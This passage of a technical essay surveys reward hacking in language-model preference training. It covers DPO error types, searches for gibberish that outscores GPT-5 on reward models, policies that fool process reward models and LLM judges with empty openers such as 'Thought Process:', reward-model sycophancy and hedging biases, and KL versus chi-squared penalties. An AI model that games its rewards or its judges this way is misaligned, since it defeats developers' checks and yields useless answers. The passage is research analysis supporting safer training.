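Errors can also arise when a response appears in the data only once or twice. Human choices are partly random, so a bad response sometimes wins. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response that is 1 point worse than another still wins 27% of the time. Over many comparisons, its defeats outnumber its wins, but if it appears only once and wins, training keeps pushing its score up because the data contain no defeat to counter the win.

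Rashidinejad and Tian describe two types of reward hacking that can occur when preference data cover some responses poorly. In Type I, a bad response looks better than it is, and training makes the policy produce it more often. In Type II, a good response looks worse than it is, and training makes the policy stop producing it.

They prove that DPO and several variants suffer from both, using problems with three possible responses and true rewards between 0 and 1. In the Type I case, the data mostly cover good responses, but a single comparison favouring a bad one is enough to mislead training. With probability at least 9.9%, the trained policy's average true reward is more than 0.15 below the best available policy's. This holds for any dataset of two or more comparisons and, for DPO, at any positive β.

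The KL penalty doesn't stop a policy from exploiting scores that few comparisons support, because it measures distance from the reference policy, not the evidence behind a score. If the reference policy gives three responses equal probability, raising one of them to 50% and splitting the rest evenly produces a KL divergence of only 0.06 nats, whether that response appeared in one comparison or a thousand. Rashidinejad and Tian note that a stronger penalty used in one DPO variant has a theoretical guarantee if the comparisons come from the initial policy. The guarantee doesn't apply when developers reuse comparisons of other models' responses, as they often do.

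Like a spurious region, a Type I error leaves a bad response with low energy. A misleading label causes the error by raising the response's reward, whereas in the hypothesis about spurious regions, training never lowers it. More comparisons involving the response should correct either error.

The Type II proof starts with the best available policy and a dataset that rarely includes its best response. With the same minimum probability of 9.9%, preference training lowers the policy's average true reward by more than 0.1. Training has raised the energy of a good response, so the model loses a mode instead of gaining a spurious one. People reviewing the trained policy's answers could notice a Type I error because the bad response appears among them. A Type II error would be harder to notice because the good response has become rare, and new comparisons collected from the trained policy would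 seldom include it.

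## High-reward failures found in current reward models

Preference data leave room for large errors, and researchers have tested whether trained reward models contain them by searching for bad responses with high scores. They have found two kinds. Some are gibberish that a language model would almost never write. Others read like ordinary text, such as a confident wrong answer or a solution that stops after its first line.

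Remote and nearby regions differ in how much probability the reference policy gives their responses. It gives almost none to responses in a remote region, so their reference term, −log π_ref, is very large, whereas it already sometimes generates the responses in a nearby region. The studies don't use the terms "remote" and "nearby" or report reference probabilities, so sorting the failures this way is an inference.

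### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) looked for failures on strings far outside natural language. They tested two open 8-billion-parameter reward models, one based on Llama and one on Qwen. The Llama-based model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of ordinary responses. To find the failures, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model to raise the reward score, but scrambled its readable output into nonsense before scoring it. This required access only to the scores, not to the reward model's weights.

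The table shows the average reward over 100 prompts and the share of responses that scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Each row covers eight responses per prompt, except the GPT-5 row, which covers one.

| Responses | Llama-based model: reward | Higher than GPT-5 | Qwen-based model: reward | Higher than GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
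| Optimised gibberish, first scrambling method | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Optimised gibberish, second scrambling method | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. A jumble of repeated programming terms and fragments of several languages scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. The average lead over GPT-5's answers reached 26.3 points on the Llama-based model. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of that size implies that annotators would choose GPT-5's answer about once in 260 billion comparisons.

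Random tokens scored far below GPT-5's answers on both models, so the models don't overrate all unfamiliar text. The high scores occur in specific regions that random sampling misses, and finding them requires a search. A developer who checked the Llama-based model on random text would have found nothing wrong. Adding random text to its training data as negative samples would probably not help much either, because the model already gives such text low scores.

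With the second scrambling method, responses to the Llama-based model's prompts averaged −18.15 before training, lower than random tokens, and only 9 of 800 scored higher than GPT-5's. The reinforcement learning search raised the average by about 62 points without changing the scrambling or the reward model, so the reward model's errors existed before the search began, as the hypothesis about spurious regions requires. The experiment doesn't show that missing comparisons caused these errors, and Zhang and colleagues leave training on the gibberish to future work.

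They also cut responses from the first scrambling method short and scored the shortened versions. On the Llama-based model, the shortest versions had negative scores and the first 1,792 tokens averaged about 7, but the full 2,048 tokens scored above 30. Scoring such a response as it grew would have given little sign of the jump until near the end. This could be partly because the search scored only complete responses, so it did not select for high scores on shorter ones.

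The failures also depended on the prompt. With the second method, 57 of the 800 responses failed to beat GPT-5 on the Qwen-based model. At least 48 of these came from six prompts for which all eight responses failed.

The search used no KL penalty, so nothing kept it near ordinary text. It shows that the high-reward regions exist, but not that normal training would lead a policy into them. Whether a KL-regularised policy could reach them also depends on β. Even without a penalty, a policy that starts from fluent text might have trouble reaching them, because much of the nonsense in between could score poorly, as the random tokens do, and act like the barrier at state C in the four-state example. Nobody has measured the scores along such a path.

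Researchers can check every possible answer when answers are only one token long. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for ten open reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, using the same "greatest thing ever" question as the later comparison of Llama and Gemma. A 2-billion-parameter model gave its highest scores to sensible words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope". But they also found that the reward models overvalued common tokens and gave low scores to references to some identity groups. They suggest that training against harmful text may have caused the low scores. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers, which is too many to check this way.

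### Process reward models and empty reasoning

Ordinary reinforcement learning can also find bad responses with nearly perfect scores. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution between 0 and 1. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with these scores as the only reward.

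Training against a Skywork model that estimates how likely a solution is to succeed raised the reward from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With a Qwen model that identifies the first wrong step, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

That sentence contains no mathematics, so it contains no mathematical error. The Qwen model scores a whole solution by its lowest-scoring step, so a solution with one harmless step has no other step that could lower its score. The score is arguably right as a measure of errors, and the mistake is using the absence of errors to measure how good a solution is. The model's training data may also have included few solutions that stop at the first line, in which case training would have done little to lower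 their scores. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

The Skywork model rewarded elaborate but flawed solutions. To find out how much of the trained policy's gain in score came from wording, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained policy had averaged 0.25, so wording accounted for 43% of the gain. The other 57% may not reflect better reasoning, because accuracy on the training problems had hardly improved.

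Rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered their average score by only 0.01 to 0.02. A developer who ran only that test would have concluded that wording didn't matter. But that test used a larger Skywork model, with 7 billion parameters, so the difference may not come entirely from reinforcement learning. The same tests also revealed weaknesses in how the models check logic. Inserting a false assumption lowered the larger Skywork model's average score by only 0.15, and removing the question lowered the Qwen model's by 0.07.

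Tiwari and colleagues then examined the shape of the high-reward regions. They searched for a 100-token string that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions when added to them. On the smaller Skywork model, the string raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95, and it raised the average for eight new solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. They then varied the tokens slightly and measured the volume under the resulting reward surface. The volume was about 1.5 around the optimised string and 0.7 around random tokens, which suggests that the string lies on a broad peak where nearby variations also score well.

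The volume is a rough guide to whether a policy can exploit a region. It was even larger for the Qwen model, at 1.57 compared with 0.42 around random tokens, but the optimised string lowered that model's average score from 0.66 to 0.44. The larger Skywork model was also fairly resistant, and its score rose only from 0.29 to 0.35.

Yet the Qwen model, which had resisted the token search, gave a perfect score to an empty sentence when a policy was trained against it. A reward model can therefore withstand one kind of search and fail under another. Similarly, a new sampler found low energies in an image model that the model's original sampler had missed.

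### Biases in five reward models

Other nearby failures affect large numbers of normal answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, ICML, 2026) tested five reward models, including both that Zhang and colleagues attacked, by comparing the scores of answers constructed to differ in one respect.

| Reward model | Accuracy, short correct answer | Accuracy, long correct answer | Agreement with user's wrong answer | Accuracy lost when correct answer is hedged | Average style correlation |
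|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 63% | 9.4 points | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 43% | 30.6 points | 0.12 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 24% | 23.1 points | 0.09 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 58% | 22.6 points | 0.08 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 31% | 27.1 points | 0.11 |

In the length test, each reward model had to score a correct answer to a school mathematics problem above a wrong one. The correct answers were either short, averaging 171 words, or long, averaging 477, while the wrong answers averaged 184. DeBERTa, the oldest model, showed the familiar bias toward longer answers. It did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but was right 84% of the time when the correct answer was long.

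The four newer models have the opposite bias. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues find that such efforts can go too far. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 25 points of accuracy when the correct answer became longer. Correcting for padding can therefore lower the scores of good explanations, so that a short wrong answer scores higher than a long correct one.

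Sycophancy here means giving a higher score to an answer because the user suggested it. The test used only questions on which the reward model had already scored the correct answer highest. When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, the five models scored that answer above the correct one between 24% and 63% of the time.

To test for overconfidence, Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. When the correct answer had this hedge and the wrong one didn't, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. Hedging a wrong answer usually lowered its score, though it should have raised it. On one set of mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the unhedged version only 0.7% of the time.

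The last bias concerns style. The researchers measured how typical each response was of one language model's writing compared with that of other models, and correlated this with its reward. The average correlations were weak, at around 0.1, but some individual language models had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, which would account for 4% to 16% of the variation in reward rankings. A policy could gain a little reward by moving toward a favoured style without improving its answers.

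Skywork-Llama-8B scored 89.4% on RewardBench 2 in the same study, which shows that a reward model can score well on a benchmark and still have both nearby biases and remote failures. Fein and colleagues didn't train policies against the five models, so their results show which errors a policy could exploit, but not how often policies learn to exploit them during training.

### Language models as judges of trivial answers

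Some developers use a general language model as a judge instead of training a reward model. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) reports a problem with this approach, discovered when a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and decided whether the response was correct. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs on new questions were just the words "Thought Process:", and almost all the rest were similar opening phrases. The judge accepted about 90% of these responses as correct.

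This failure occurred even though the run included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. The policy's divergence from its starting point rose sharply as its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens.

Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten trivial responses, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution". Averaged over five sets of questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 67% of them, Llama 3 70B accepted 81% and GPT-4o accepted 15%. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 12%, but accepted a blank space 58% of the time on one set of mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-72B accepted trivial responses even though its judgements of ordinary answers agreed closely with those of human annotators. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may behave differently.

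Missing negative examples could explain some of this. A Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters accepted 12.6% of the trivial responses. Ordinary training on 160,000 judged answers reduced this to 1.1%. Training the same base model on those answers plus 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong answers reduced it to 0.1%. The test phrases weren't in the added examples, so the correction generalised. However, most of the improvement came from the ordinary training.

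Zhao and colleagues suggest that a large judge may also fail because it solves the problem itself and compares its own solution with the reference answer, ignoring the response it is supposed to assess. When they removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate on school mathematics problems fell from 88% to zero. If this explanation is right, the judge fails partly because it follows the wrong procedure, not only because of gaps in its training.

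### Distance and width

As a made-up example, suppose a reference policy opens one response in 50 with "Thought process:" and ends one in 200 of those responses there. The phrase alone then has a probability of one in 10,000 and a reference term of 9.2 nats. The run that collapsed had 30,000 questions with four responses to each. In a run of that size, about 12 responses would consist only of the phrase even if the policy never changed, and the optimiser could start reinforcing it from the first of them.

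Gibberish is much further away. Even if repetition made it fairly predictable, with an average probability of one in ten per token, a 2,048-token response would have a reference term of about 4,700 nats, and an ordinary policy would never sample it by chance. Additions to a normal solution, such as the 100-token strings that fooled the smaller Skywork model, would fall in between.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automated checkers and found that the type of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the policy can learn to trigger can stop progress or cause a collapse. In one controlled experiment they describe, a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". After training, the policy's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the trigger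 was opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the policy used the trigger at the start of training, multiplied by how much reward it gained from it.

Width matters because how often a policy initially produces responses in a region depends on how many responses the region contains and how likely each one is. The overconfidence bias is very wide, since a policy can state almost any answer without hedging. It also has a simple internal form. When Fein and colleagues removed a single direction from the reward models' activations, the average loss from hedging a correct answer fell from 22.6 points to almost nothing. The same approach failed for sycophancy because it reduced agreement with correct suggestions as well as wrong ones.

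The trivial answers that judges accept cover a smaller range, but they don't depend on one exact phrase. Zhao and colleagues looked for sentences similar to the ones they had tested, and GPT-4o accepted one of these, "Let me solve it step by step.", on 43% of school mathematics problems.

The width of the gibberish regions is harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues found high-scoring strings with both scrambling methods, so each reward model probably has more than one such region. With the second method on the Llama-based model, the best and worst of eight responses to a prompt differed by less than 2 points on average. That could mean the region contains many variants, or only that the trained model had settled on nearly identical outputs. Random sampling missed these regions, so they must occupy a tiny share of all possible strings.

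Spurious high-reward regions near a policy's outputs can also expand as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak language models but 17% from strong ones, presumably because stronger models make more convincing mistakes. These figures come from separate models rather than one policy during training, but if the same thing happens during reinforcement learning, testing the checker on the initial policy's answers will underestimate how many errors the final policy can exploit.

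## When a spurious region takes over the optimal policy

The harm a spurious region can do depends on how much of the policy's output falls in it. The formula for π* gives this share for an idealised run, in which training reaches the target distribution exactly.

### The crossover condition

Take a set B of bad responses and a set G of good responses to the same prompt. Suppose every response in B has reward r_B and every response in G has reward r_G. Adding up π* over each set gives

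π*(B) = π_ref(B) exp(r_B/β) / Z and π*(G) = π_ref(G) exp(r_G/β) / Z

As with two single responses, Z cancels, so B gets more probability than G when

log π_ref(B) + r_B/β > log π_ref(G) + r_G/β

If B has the higher reward but was less likely before training, the two sets are equal at

β* = (r_B − r_G) / log(π_ref(G)/π_ref(B))

The denominator is how many nats less likely B is than G under the reference policy, so β* is B's reward lead per nat. The optimal policy favours G when β is above β* and B when it is below. In the café example, "great value" leads "good food" by 3 points and is 4.1 nats less likely, so the policy favours it once β falls below 0.73. If a bad set has a reward lead and is as likely as the good set under the reference policy, the optimal policy favours it at every β.

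*Rate or Fate?* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with noisy checkers, splits the KL divergence into parts that explain the condition. One part depends only on p, the total probability of bad responses. The others measure how much the policy has shifted probability among the bad responses and among the good ones. If rewards are equal within each set, these shifts gain no reward, so only the first part remains. Its slope with respect to p is the change in the log odds of a bad response, and the optimum is where β times this change equals the reward lead. If bad responses start at 1%, a lead of β raises them to 2.7%, and a lead of 4.6β raises them to 50%.

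Rewards usually vary within a set. The condition still holds if r_B stands for

r_B = β log(average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses in B)

and r_G is defined in the same way. This value lies between the set's average reward and its highest reward, and it moves toward the highest as β falls. If one response in 100 in a region scores 5 and the rest score 0, the region's effective reward is 0.9 at β = 1 and 2.7 at β = 0.5. A few extreme scores can therefore make a region competitive under a weak penalty even though its average reward is low.

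### A three-response example

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example of a rare bad response taking over the optimal policy. The learned reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature that people don't value.

| Response | π_ref | True quality | Spurious feature | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
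| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This reward looks good on the reference policy's own responses. Its correlation with true quality is 0.88, because the model ranks the two common responses correctly and the third hardly ever appears. Gans shows that average quality starts at 0.743 and falls to 0.4 as β approaches zero. Computing the optimal policy at intermediate β gives the following values.

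| β | Share of response 3 | Average learned reward | Average true quality | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| 0.03 | 7.3% | 0.620 | 0.861 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 23.2% | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| 0.005 | 69.0% | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |

The learned reward rises all the way down the table, while true quality rises and then falls. This is the usual pattern of reward hacking, and it appears here without any sampling error. At first, weakening the penalty mostly moves probability from response 2 to response 1, which improves true quality. Once response 2 has almost no probability left, the reward can rise further only by moving probability from response 1 to response 3.

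Response 3 becomes more likely than response 1 once β drops below β* = 0.02/log(24.5), or about 0.006, but quality starts falling well before that. It peaks at 0.862 near β = 0.035, and by β = 0.008 the policy is no better than before training, although response 3 still has less than a third of the probability.

The size of the reward lead is a poor predictor of the harm. Response 3's reward is only 0.02 higher than response 1's, but its true quality is 0.5 lower. A weaker penalty makes the policy more sensitive to small reward differences at the top of the ranking, whatever their cause.

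Gans also proves that if the learned reward equals true quality, the optimal policy is at least as good as the reference policy at every β. The same is true if the reward is true quality plus an error that is statistically independent of quality under the reference policy. In that case, exp(r/β) is the product of a quality factor and an error factor. The error factor has the same average at every level of quality, so it cancels, and quality improves just as it would under a perfect reward of the same scale. The decline in the table therefore requires errors that depend on the kind of response, as they do when a reward model overrates one region.

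Gans recommends keeping the model general and selecting among its answers afterwards when the objective may change, but this doesn't avoid the problem if the selection uses the same flawed reward. Best-of-N picks response 3 whenever it appears among the N samples. Average quality peaks at 0.844 with four samples and falls to 0.65 with 35, when response 3 is picked about half the time. The size of response 3's lead doesn't affect these results.

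### Remote gibberish and nearby errors

The crossover condition gives a rough idea of whether a policy trained with a KL penalty would settle on the gibberish that Zhang, Huo and colleagues found. On the Llama-based reward model, their strings of up to 2,048 tokens scored an average of 26.3 points higher than GPT-5's answers. The strings' reference probabilities are unknown, so the following figures are only illustrative.

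If the reference policy gives each token of gibberish a log-probability 2 nats lower than a token of ordinary text, the difference over 2,048 tokens is 4,096 nats. Gibberish then takes over the optimal policy only if β is below 26.3/4,096, or about 0.006. If the difference is 8 nats per token, the threshold is about 0.002. The reference policy's own answers would probably score lower than GPT-5's, which would raise both thresholds somewhat.

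The number of high-scoring strings also matters, because π_ref(B) is a sum over the whole region. But even 10^100 equally likely strings would raise log π_ref(B) by only 230 nats compared with a single such string.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) measured both quantities for a single string. They searched for a 133-token input that would score highly on Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for responses from the language model Llama 2-chat. Its log probability under Llama 2-chat was −1,339.7, or about −10 nats per token, so its crossover value is about 0.0014. At the same log probability per token, the crossover value for the 2,048-token gibberish would be about 0.0013.

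Kwa and colleagues also considered a policy that used this string in 1% of its responses and otherwise behaved like Llama 2-chat. This policy would have a divergence of 13.35 nats but would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. With the same divergence, a policy could give only ordinary responses that score in the top 1 in 600,000, which would raise the average reward much more.

Reward errors near the reference policy can do the same damage with a much smaller reward lead. In the earlier made-up example, the phrase "Thought process:" adds 9.2 nats of KL divergence. At β = 0.006, it would take over with a lead of 0.06 points, whereas gibberish at 2 nats per token would need 26.3 points. Under a KL penalty, moderate errors near the reference policy should therefore usually matter more than enormous errors far away.

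This conclusion can fail if rewards rise quickly enough with distance.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Suppose B contains every response with a reward above some level x, and ordinary responses have rewards near zero. The crossover value for B is then roughly x divided by −log P(r > x), where P is the probability under the reference policy. The table compares rewards that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and rewards for which P(r > x) = 1/x³.

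| Reward level x | Bell curve: cost in nats | Bell curve: β* | Power law: cost in nats | Power law: β* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.6 | 0.45 | 3.3 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 53 | 0.19 | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 454 | 0.066 | 10.2 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 0.002 | 20.7 | 48 |

With the bell curve, the penalty must be weaker for more extreme rewards to take over, whereas with the power law, more extreme rewards can take over under stronger penalties. Under the power law, whatever β the developer chooses, some sufficiently extreme reward level has a crossover value above β.

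Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if exp(tx) · P(r > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every positive t. Equivalently, −log P(r > x), in nats, grows more slowly than any positive multiple of x. The partition function Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy. For a heavy tail, Z is infinite for every β, so the target distribution doesn't exist. If the tail falls off as exp(−x), Z is finite only for β above 1.

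Their main theorem shows that a KL penalty can fail badly in this case. For any heavy-tailed reward distribution, any target average reward and any limit on the KL divergence, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. The proof works by moving a little probability to responses with very high rewards. With the power law, moving 1% of the probability to rewards above 1,000 raises the average by about 15, with a divergence of 0.15 nats. Moving one part in 100,000 to rewards above a million gives the same increase with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. With the bell curve, an increase of 15 requires a divergence of at least 112 nats.

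Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" for cases where the reward grows without limit but true quality ends up no better than the reference policy's. The name comes from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If true quality has a light tail, a policy that barely diverges from the reference policy has almost the same average quality, so any large gain in reward must be almost entirely error. Their theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them, and they think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing.

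They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as β falls. This follows from the cancellation described above, as long as Z is finite.

Light-tailed errors can still lead to mediocre responses if the errors depend on true quality. In one counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true quality V follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward is exact when V is outside the range −1 to 1, and inside that range it has an added error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality. Selecting only responses with very high rewards still yields mediocre ones, because a large error on a mediocre response is much more common than exceptional quality. (They give the limit of average quality as 0, but the calculation gives 1, the top of the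 noisy range.) Kwa and colleagues suggest that such dependence explains why researchers see overoptimisation even though reward models appear to have light tails.

### Measuring the tails of reward models

A real reward model accepts a limited number of tokens, so it has finitely many possible inputs. Its scores therefore have a maximum, and Z is finite. Kwa and colleagues treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well. With such a reward, a few extreme scores could account for nearly all of Z when β is small.

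They tested two open reward models. They used an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters to score 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens, and the scores looked roughly like a bell curve. They used Starling 7B-alpha to score both random strings and 16,000 responses sampled from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The response scores again looked like a bell curve, but the random-string scores were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. They consider the evidence consistent with light tails overall.

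Their random sample would probably miss any region that the reference policy reaches less than once in 16,000 responses, or about 10 nats away. Their token search went further into the tail but ran for only 1,000 iterations, and they acknowledge that a stronger search might find higher scores. The later gibberish study found very large leads, although on a different reward model with a different scale.

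Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also note that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. To study heavy tails, they created them by raising the size of each reward from a small reward model to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. This leaves the ranking of responses unchanged but stretches the extremes, so a reward of 2 becomes 256 at the 8th power. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the transformed rewards and measured true quality with a stronger reward model that was not used in training.

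Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the stretched rewards made the stronger model's scores rise and then collapse, while the training reward generally kept rising. Since the ranking hadn't changed, the collapse came from the larger reward differences. This result doesn't show that ordinary reward models have heavy tails.

A follow-up experiment repeated part of the gibberish attack with penalties. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy wrote responses of up to 512 tokens, and the Llama-based reward model scored the scrambled versions. With a KL penalty, the distribution of rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a bell curve. An independent reward model's scores rose and then fell.

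This result is consistent with the estimate that gibberish is too remote for a KL-regularised policy to reach. The KL penalty applied to the policy's text before scrambling, so even the untrained policy's fluent responses were nonsense by the time the reward model scored them. Scrambling therefore removed most of the distance that normally keeps a policy out of these regions.

### Penalties on large probability ratios

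The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of π/π_ref, so making a rare response a million times as likely is relatively cheap. The χ² divergence averages the squared ratio instead:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y|x) [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1]²

In the power-law example, moving 1% of the probability to rewards above 1,000 gives a χ² divergence of about 100,000. Moving one part in 100,000 to rewards above a million gives a χ² divergence of about 100 million, although its KL divergence is much smaller. Under χ², going further into the tail therefore no longer reduces the divergence needed to raise the expected reward.

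Replacing the KL term with (β/2)χ² and setting the derivative to zero, as before, gives the optimal policy

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max(0, r(x, y) − t) / β

where the threshold t makes the probabilities add up to one. Responses with rewards below t get no probability, and above t the weight grows in proportion to the reward rather than exponentially. Dai and Du show that both rules belong to a family in which the choice of divergence determines the reweighting. The KL divergence gives an exponential, and other members give powers of the reward.

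In the three-response example, quality peaks at 0.878 under the χ² penalty, slightly higher than the peak of 0.862 under KL. Response 3 overtakes response 1 at β = 0.0008 instead of 0.006, though the two penalties measure β on different scales. The χ² penalty delays the takeover but doesn't correct the reward, so its policy, like the KL policy, gives only response 3 as β approaches zero.

Its advantage is clearer for very rare regions. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, use a bound on the average size of the reward error over a policy's responses:

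average error under π ≤ √(1 + χ²) · ε

Here ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error under the reference policy. Suppose the reward model overrates one response in a million by 10 points and is otherwise exact, so ε is 0.01. A policy with a χ² divergence of 3 from the reference policy can then have an average error of at most 0.02. The KL divergence and ε alone don't give a comparable limit. A policy with a KL divergence of 6.2 nats could put half its probability on the overrated responses and have an average error of 5. Its χ² divergence would be about 250,000.

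The same penalty would also hold back excellent answers that the reference policy rarely gives. Hsu and colleagues found this tradeoff when selecting among sampled answers. They report that Huang and colleagues argued that KL regularisation can be too weak to prevent reward hacking and proposed linear reweighting based on χ². Hsu and colleagues compared this method with best-of-N and exponential reweighting, using three language models and four reward models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

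As the number of samples, N, rose to 1,024, best-of-N and exponential reweighting eventually lost accuracy in many settings while the learned reward kept rising. Linear reweighting avoided the decline but stopped improving early. The proposed method chooses a rule between linear and exponential for each prompt, based on the highest rewards among the samples. It reached higher accuracy than the linear rule without the later decline.

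They use "heavy tail" differently from Kwa and colleagues. They scale rewards to between 0 and 1 and call a tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum. Their estimates varied widely across 500 prompts, which supports adjusting the penalty for each prompt. But the estimates don't show whether rare responses have extreme unbounded rewards.

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested Rényi divergences, which penalise large probability ratios more strongly at higher orders. The family includes log(1 + χ²) at order 2 and approaches KL at order 1. The researchers prove that a fixed limit on a Rényi divergence of order above 1 also limits the gain in learned reward for a broad class of heavy tails, though not for power laws. In their experiments with stretched rewards, the independent score rose and typically levelled off at orders 2 to 10, instead of collapsing. Orders 2 and 4 had the same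 effect in the gibberish test.

Some of the stability in the experiments could come from a stronger penalty rather than from the different shape of the divergence. The experiments used β = 1 for every order, and a Rényi divergence of higher order is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the same β gives a stronger penalty. The gibberish test is also less decisive because another reward model measured true quality by scoring scrambled text, and no readable answer improved. The theorem limits only the learned reward, and the three-response example shows that true quality can fall sharply while that reward rises by less than 0.1.

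Kwa and colleagues cite Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, who found that a KL penalty on a policy's individual actions can be ineffective and proposed penalising changes in how often the policy visits each state instead. Kwa and colleagues point out that their own result also applies to this penalty if it uses KL to measure those changes.

### Choosing β

The crossover condition shows why a KL coefficient means little without the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect on π* as dividing β by 10. The coefficients in the experiments described here range from 1 in the tests with stretched rewards to 0 in the original gibberish attack, where there is no crossover to calculate. The run that collapsed to "Thought Process:" used 0.01.

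Some developers set a target for the KL divergence and adjust β during training to stay near it, which Kwa and colleagues describe as common practice. A target limits how often a policy can use a remote region. If always producing gibberish would mean a divergence of 4,096 nats, a policy held to 10 nats can produce it in at most about one response in 400. With a reward lead of 26.3 points, that would raise the average reward by only 0.06 points. The same target would let the policy switch entirely to a phrase if doing so meant a divergence of 9.2 nats.

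The optimal policy only partly explains the run that collapsed. The judge in that run rewarded only the responses it accepted. If the reward was 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, then at β = 0.01 an accepted response would gain 100 nats over a rejected one, so the penalty was far too weak to keep the policy away from the phrase. But the judge presumably accepted most correct answers too, and for a given question, π* would keep accepted responses in the same proportions as the reference policy. If the reference policy answered correctly half the time and wrote only the phrase once in 10,000 attempts, the optimal policy would write it about once in 5,000. The phrase could dominate only on questions that the reference policy almost never answered correctly. The trained policy wrote little besides the phrase, so it was probably far from π*. The weak penalty allowed the collapse, but explaining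 it also requires looking at how training searches for reward.

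## What policy optimisers find before they converge

Training usually stops before the policy matches π*. An optimiser can only select or reinforce responses it has produced, so the result also depends on the starting policy, how many responses the optimiser draws and how far it can move.

| Method | Source of responses | Effect of a larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient (PPO, GRPO) | The current policy, which changes during training | Moves the policy further from the reference policy |
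| Best-of-N | The reference policy | Selects harder for high reward |
| MCMC | Revisions of an earlier response | Approximates a fixed target more closely |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | A population of weighted candidates | Approximates a fixed target more closely |

The image models of Nijkamp and colleagues produced realistic samples when the sampler ran for as many steps as in training, and bad ones when it ran for longer. By analogy, a reward model that looks sound under one optimiser should fail under a stronger optimiser or a longer run.

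### Learning from rare successes

Policy-gradient methods change the policy's parameters in the direction of

average of A(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x)

over the policy's own responses. The advantage A measures how much better a response scored than expected. A response that the policy never draws adds nothing to this average, however high its reward would have been.

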